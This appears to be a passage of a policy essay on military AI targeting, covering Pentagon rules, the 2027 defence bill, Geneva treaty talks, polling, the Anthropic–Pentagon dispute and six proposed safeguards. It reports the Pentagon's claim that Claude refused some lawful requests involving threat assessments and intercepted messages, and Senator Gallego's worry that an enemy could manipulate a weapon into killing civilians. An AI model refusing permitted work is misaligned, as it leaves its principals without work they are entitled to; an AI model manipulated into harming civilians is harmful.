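Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to Hegseth that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American troops, in the hope that the host will close its bases (Gallego, 2026). Most critics of the order overlook this danger. Gallego also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by bad recommendations from targeting software.

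In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting manual. It describes a future move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements can both be true, because the official was describing current practice and the manual describes a possible future. The manual also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

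### Why targeting software mostly escapes these rules

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It treats a drone's own software as part of a semi-autonomous weapon if the software points out possible targets to the operator, but it probably doesn't cover a program that does the same job on a map at headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes the related criticism that people still apply the official definition by looking at the drone or missile, even though the definition depends on what a system does.

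The rules can produce odd results. A drone that hunts radar transmitters along an empty coast needs approval from senior officials twice, while a program that proposes 1,000 targets a day to hurried reviewers needs no such approval, although it could easily endanger more civilians. The same boundary applies in the treaty talks in Geneva. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) cautions against confusing Israel's Lavender with an autonomous weapon.

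There are three reasons to draw the line there. Targeting staff use many kinds of software, from spreadsheets to language models, and it would be hard to define which ones need a special review. Compliance would also be harder to check than it is for drones, which an inspector can examine, because no government is likely to let foreigners inspect its targeting cell. And existing law covers the person who approves the strike. These are good arguments against putting such software in the same treaty, but not against a military reviewing it under its own rules.

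The House version of the 2027 US defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that materially influences target development or recommends attacks, as Hudson explains. The Senate committee's version would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require records of the data and logic used to select targets. It would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate version has been stalled since a procedural vote failed that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic leadership.

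### Where the treaty talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on a final report with elements for a future agreement, but left open whether that agreement should be binding. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted governments to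 conclude by the end of 2026.

The month before, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The full Assembly usually votes on such resolutions in December, but they are not binding.

More than 100 states want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, argues that governments must act before these weapons become part of ordinary military practice. The UN human rights office says that armed groups and criminals could acquire autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

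The United States opposed binding rules and Russia dragged out the talks, according to The Guardian's account as summarised by LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site. One reason for American reluctance, found in US doctrine, is that an opponent's advances in AI might force the United States to adopt fully autonomous systems. Supporters of the American position can also argue that existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, and that strict testing prevents more mistakes than a ban Russia might ignore. The fear of being the only side to obey is reasonable, but it is also a reason to seek a treaty that includes rivals.

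Supporters could try to negotiate outside the convention so that no country has a veto. Campaigners did this with landmines in the 1990s and got a treaty, but Russia and the United States never joined. Ukraine joined but moved to leave in 2025 because Russia was not bound by the treaty.

Ukraine argues that a country under attack can't wait for lawyers to agree. Hoskins has doubts about the human in the loop, but he accepts that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Yet LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol on autonomous weapons, and UNITED24 Media reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation. This prohibition is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's reported tests of fully autonomous weapons in Crimea, unless the ministry exempts tests.

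Nobody in the main treaty camp proposes a ban on all military autonomy. The argument from survival is strong against such a ban, but the Red Cross's plan would let Ukraine keep terminal guidance and interceptors that attack other drones. Ukraine would have to give up machines that search for infantry by themselves. These machines would save the most manpower but also carry the greatest risk of killing the wrong people.

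### What the public supports

Treaty campaigners can point to some public support. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States for Jungherr and colleagues. Respondents rated six military uses of AI. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased, and in every country it was lowest for fully autonomous lethal force.

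Survey respondents did not reject military AI in general. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI brings benefits, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. Slightly unexpectedly, people who saw AI as risky tended to support its military use more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard it as a dangerous necessity.

The survey was done a month before the war with Iran, so it can't show how people reacted to the school strike, and it didn't include Ukrainians. A short description of software that advises a person may also sound safer than the software is in practice, because it didn't tell respondents that the person might have 20 seconds to decide. Governments that want to ban machines from choosing human targets probably have public support, but the results are a much weaker guide to what people would think of a rushed approval process if it were explained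 to them.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic has tried to limit the military's use of its AI model Claude by contract. The company signed a $200 million deal with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

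Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens privacy. The Pentagon argued that commanders could not be sure Claude would carry out a lawful task when they needed it to. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the Pentagon, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments or intercepted messages about violence.

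Talks failed, and in February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it more often gives to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors must now certify that they don't use Claude in their military work, as Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

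The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government under a law that narrowly defines a supply-chain risk as an adversary that may sabotage a system. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

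On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that only its actions mattered, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's open and honest restrictions as this kind of risk.

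After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies could still use it. Lin's order remained in force, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how a country fights. Ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have solved its problem, because Palantir had built Claude into Maven. Anthropic's best argument is that it stated its limits openly, so the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier without labeling the company a security risk.

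The dispute is likely to affect other companies whatever the courts decide. Trump's June order requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the order as ending contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

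Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would have made little difference to targeting in Iran. Hudson, citing The Washington Post, writes that Maven and Claude were used there to suggest coordinates and rank targets. A system used this way is not a fully autonomous weapon as long as a person approves each strike, even if that person barely checks the target.

### Six safeguards and what they cost

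Armed forces could adopt more direct safeguards without waiting for a treaty. Each of the six below would catch a different failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it would catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates on target data | A closed barracks that is still on the list | Analysts to recheck old entries |
| Independent second source | A single mistaken report, or one that someone has copied | Delay, and real targets that only one sensor can detect |
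| Limit on approvals per hour | Reviews too short to find an error | A backlog, in which some targets escape |
| Test cases with known errors | Reviewers who approve almost everything | Review time, and the danger that someone fires at a false target |
| Logs | None before the strike, but they help trace an error afterwards | Secure storage, and staff who fear blame |
| Pause and audit after grave civilian harm | An error that is about to happen again | Loss of the system during a war |

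Expiry dates on target entries take few staff to maintain in peacetime. If a force has 20,000 fixed targets and rechecks each once a year, at two hours apiece, it must check about 55 a day, which is full-time work for roughly 20 analysts once weekends and holidays are included. A bored analyst might renew entries without looking, so the system should require a new image before it accepts a new date.

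Requiring a second source prevents more mistakes but misses more targets. In the earlier example of 10,000 buildings, drone reports alone pointed to 80 military buildings and 396 civilian ones. If a fully independent source of the same quality had to confirm each report, about 16 of the civilian buildings and 64 of the military ones would remain. Missing 16 real targets to spare 380 civilian buildings is an easy choice in a planned campaign, but it is harder if one of those targets contains a launcher that is about to fire.

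A limit on approvals works only if it depends on the number of reviewers. Twenty teams that spend half an hour on each target can approve 40 an hour. If the commander sends half the teams elsewhere and the limit stays at 40, the time per target falls to 15 minutes.

The commander could check whether half an hour is enough by planting fake proposals as test cases. If 1% of 1,000 daily proposals were fakes, reviewers would see 50 in five days. A catch rate of 80% on 50 cases is accurate to within about 11 percentage points, which is good enough to tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

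Logs should record the approval, what was on the reviewer's screen and how long it was there. Otherwise they are mainly useful for blaming the last person who clicked. The Senate committee's bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they should be far more common than disasters. Each time a reviewer rejects a school as a target, the force can find out how it got onto the target list and look for other entries with the same fault.

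Hudson proposes that, after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military suspend the system involved in comparable missions, let independent reviewers examine the data and approvals, and publish an account of the software's role. He borrows the idea of a pause from software engineering, where a team stops releasing new features once failures exceed an agreed level. The Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when there are doubts about their reliability or legality.

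An enemy could invent a massacre, or put a launcher next to a school, to make its opponent pause its software. During the pause, staff would have to go back to slower methods, which might be less accurate. A narrower pause would avoid much of this. For example, after a strike on a wrongly listed building, a force could stop attacking fixed sites with old entries until someone had rechecked them, but continue to attack launchers that a drone is filming.

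All six safeguards need people to run them, and the Pentagon has few available. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once troops were using them, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few for a reliable department-wide rate. But the office that helps teach Pentagon staff the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.
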